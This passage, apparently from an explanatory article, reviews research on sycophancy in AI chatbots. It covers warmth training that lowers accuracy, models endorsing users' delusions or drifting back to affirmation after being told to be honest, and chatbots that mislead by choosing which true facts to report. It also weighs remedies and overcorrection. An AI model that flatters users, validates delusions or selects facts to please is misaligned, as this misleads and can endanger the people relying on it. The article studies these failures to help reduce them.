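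This is strong evidence that the warmth training caused the errors, but weaker evidence against enthusiasm in general, because the training added "validating language" as well as empathy, informal wording and pronouns such as "we". Validation is close to sycophancy. A model trained to say "that makes sense" more often may learn to say it about things that don't make sense. Adding only cheerful phrases such as "Happy to help!" might have a smaller effect, or none.

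The researchers found a similar but weaker and less consistent effect when they simply instructed models to be warm. The instruction lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama when the question contained a false belief. This is a concern for any company that writes "be warm and supportive" in a system prompt and doesn't retest the model's answers.

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this drawback. They suggest, but did not test, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. OpenAI's results with GPT-5 give some reason for optimism. The company made the model friendlier in August 2025 and reported no increase in flattery in its internal tests.

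Some commercial models also seem able to comfort people without endorsing what they believe, for example by acknowledging a frightened person's fear without agreeing that her neighbours are spying on her. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) examined conversations with users who were deluded or distressed. It counted a reply as "unsafe empathy" if it validated the user's emotions while also confirming a delusion or enabling harm. In the delusional conversations, 73% to 81% of the open models' validating replies were unsafe, compared with less than 5% for two proprietary models. The study measured safety rather than factual accuracy, and it doesn't identify what the two companies did differently.

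### Instructions that reduce sycophancy

The easiest remedy is to ask the chatbot to agree less. Lee reports that in a Georgia Tech simulation publicised in October 2026, an instruction not to simply agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. With that reduction, a chatbot that had endorsed 40 out of 100 delusional claims would endorse about 10. Lee questions whether people would want a chatbot with that setting, given how much participants in Hall and Hart's experiment enjoyed the agreeable one.

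Rewording the user's message may reduce sycophancy more than telling the model how to behave. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on matched questions and statements about hobbies, relationships and health. The models showed almost no sycophancy when a user asked whether something was true, but sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale when a user asserted the same thing. It rose further when users sounded more certain, so "I am convinced" drew more agreement than "I believe".

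The institute then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy much more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when one model reworded the statement and another answered, presumably because the second model's input didn't show how committed the user was. A user can do the same by replacing "I think this essay is ready to submit" with "Is this essay ready to submit?"

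That advice may not fully apply to praise. The institute's experiment used single, invented messages and dealt with agreement, whereas SyPr found more excess praise when users added "What do you think?" to their work. Asking a question removes the user's stated opinion, but it also invites an evaluation, and users who ask for one have usually revealed which answer they hope for.

An instruction to be honest can also lose its effect over a long conversation. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, had models talk to simulated users with delusional ideas. Telling a model to "be honest" at the fourth turn made it push back, but within a few turns it was affirming the user again. The models correctly criticised the same claims when shown them outside the conversation, so they did not lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects that models return to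 affirming the user because they did so earlier in the conversation, but has not tested this. The samples were small, and most of the interventions were tested on only one model.

If Luthra is right, an assistant would judge work more honestly in a new conversation than on the twentieth turn of a friendly one. A novelist who has spent a month revising a manuscript with an assistant could paste it into a new chat and ask what a publisher would object to.

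### Changing the model

Training could provide a more lasting remedy, but results so far are uneven. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a method that corrects only the few parts of a network most closely linked to sycophancy. The method reduced flattery and deference on some tests of small Gemma models of two sizes, but it did not consistently beat another method at both sizes.

Developers also need a good measure of flattery to train it away. Scoring whether a model endorses a false statement is fairly simple, but to score undeserved praise, developers need to know how much praise the work deserves. Training might also exploit any weakness in the measure. For example, SyPr counts only excess praise, so a model that never praised anyone would get a perfect score, and training on that score alone could produce a model that doesn't praise even excellent work.

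### Too much correction

Efforts to reduce sycophancy can overcorrect, producing a model that never praises or one that disregards what users say. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) compares two instructions that developers might use. The milder one tells the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing and to point out problems gently. The more assertive one tells it to put truthfulness above approval and to treat a user's claims as hypotheses. It also includes the sentence "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back."

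The word "merely" is important because users who object are sometimes right. Suppose that in 100 disagreements the user is right 30 times and the model 70 times. The model would end up with 30 correct answers if it always switched to the user's answer and 70 if it never switched. If it considered each objection and picked the right side in 85 cases, it would do better than under either policy. A test that includes only mistaken users would give a perfect score to a model that never switches.

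*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this problem and argues that remedies should preserve a model's ability to change its mind. The same concern applies to Blank and colleagues' label-swapping experiment, after which OLMo 3 almost never abandoned a correct answer. That is an excellent result if the model still accepts valid corrections, but a test that includes only correct answers can't show whether it does.

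A model can also criticise for show. An independent analysis with the same title as Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution*, asked Claude models whether they endorsed that document. In their written reasoning, the models considered two ways of going wrong: endorsing it to please and "performing criticism to seem independent". An assistant that must find three faults in every essay has the second problem, and its criticism, like the Des Moines studio's medals, is uninformative.

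Needless criticism can do harm too. A student who cuts her best paragraph because an assistant objected to it needlessly is worse off than if it had flattered her. Coldness may also drive people to a more flattering product. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study found the accuracy-first version of the model less respectful than the others, and many ChatGPT users protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

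Developers can catch both kinds of error by testing models on contrasting cases. They can give the model strong and weak essays and check that it praises the strong ones more, then have simulated users raise valid and invalid objections and check that it yields only to the valid ones. A model that gives every essay equally little praise would fail the first test, and one that rejects every objection would fail the second.

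### Encouragement in teaching and distress

There is a reasonable case for praising some people's work more than it deserves. A beginner who is told every fault in her first short story may never write a second. Teachers often judge that keeping a pupil working matters more for the moment than an exact assessment, and a pupil can't improve at something she has given up. On this view, a teacher can be slightly generous with praise now and give the accurate assessment when the pupil is able to use it.

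The usual reply is that encouragement can be specific and true. "The argument between the sisters sounds real, and the ending needs another draft" gives the beginner a reason to continue and something to do next. A teacher can also say "Keep going" or "Most first stories have this problem" without rating the story. These remarks are as warm as flattery, but they don't lead the beginner to believe that the story is ready for a magazine.

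This doesn't cover work that has no real strengths. A tutor who insists on finding one will end up praising something trivial, such as the font. For such work, honest encouragement is about effort or progress, if there has been any. "You're rapidly improving" was among the compliments that Audrey Vokes's teachers used to sell her lessons, so praise for progress needs evidence as much as praise for quality does. A chatbot that has seen both drafts can provide that evidence by pointing to a sentence that improved.

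Postponing judgment is also riskier for a chatbot than for a teacher. A teacher can be generous in September and raise the standard when the pupil returns in October. A chatbot may never see the story again, and the pupil may act on its praise the same evening.

People in distress need more care, and an accurate list of their mistakes may be the wrong response. UK AISI acknowledges that some validation or emotional support can be entirely appropriate. But the risk depends on what the assistant validates. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for models used in mental health, treats resistance to flattery as part of a counsellor's professional integrity. A model that approves of a client's harmful behaviour or distorted thinking to build rapport may reinforce it.

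*Lost in Delusion* suggests that the right response depends on the user's situation. Models that accepted a user's account for several turns in a row were slightly more likely to steer distressed users towards safety or help, but much less likely to do so for deluded users. These are correlations, but they make sense. A grieving man's account of his loss is probably true, and accepting it helps him talk, whereas a model that accepts a deluded man's account has no reason to warn him.

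An assistant can mislead users by selecting which true things to tell them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically models users who update their beliefs perfectly on the evidence they receive. In one version, the chatbot could report only facts, and users knew it might be sycophantic. Their false beliefs still spiralled significantly more often when the chatbot was sycophantic at least 20% of the time, because it could choose facts that supported the user. The researchers suspect that selected facts are harder to recognise as sycophancy than invented ones.

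Real users reason less well than these imaginary ones, so a tutor that offers only specific, true compliments could still mislead a pupil about how good her story is. If she is about to send the story out, the tutor also has to mention the weak ending.
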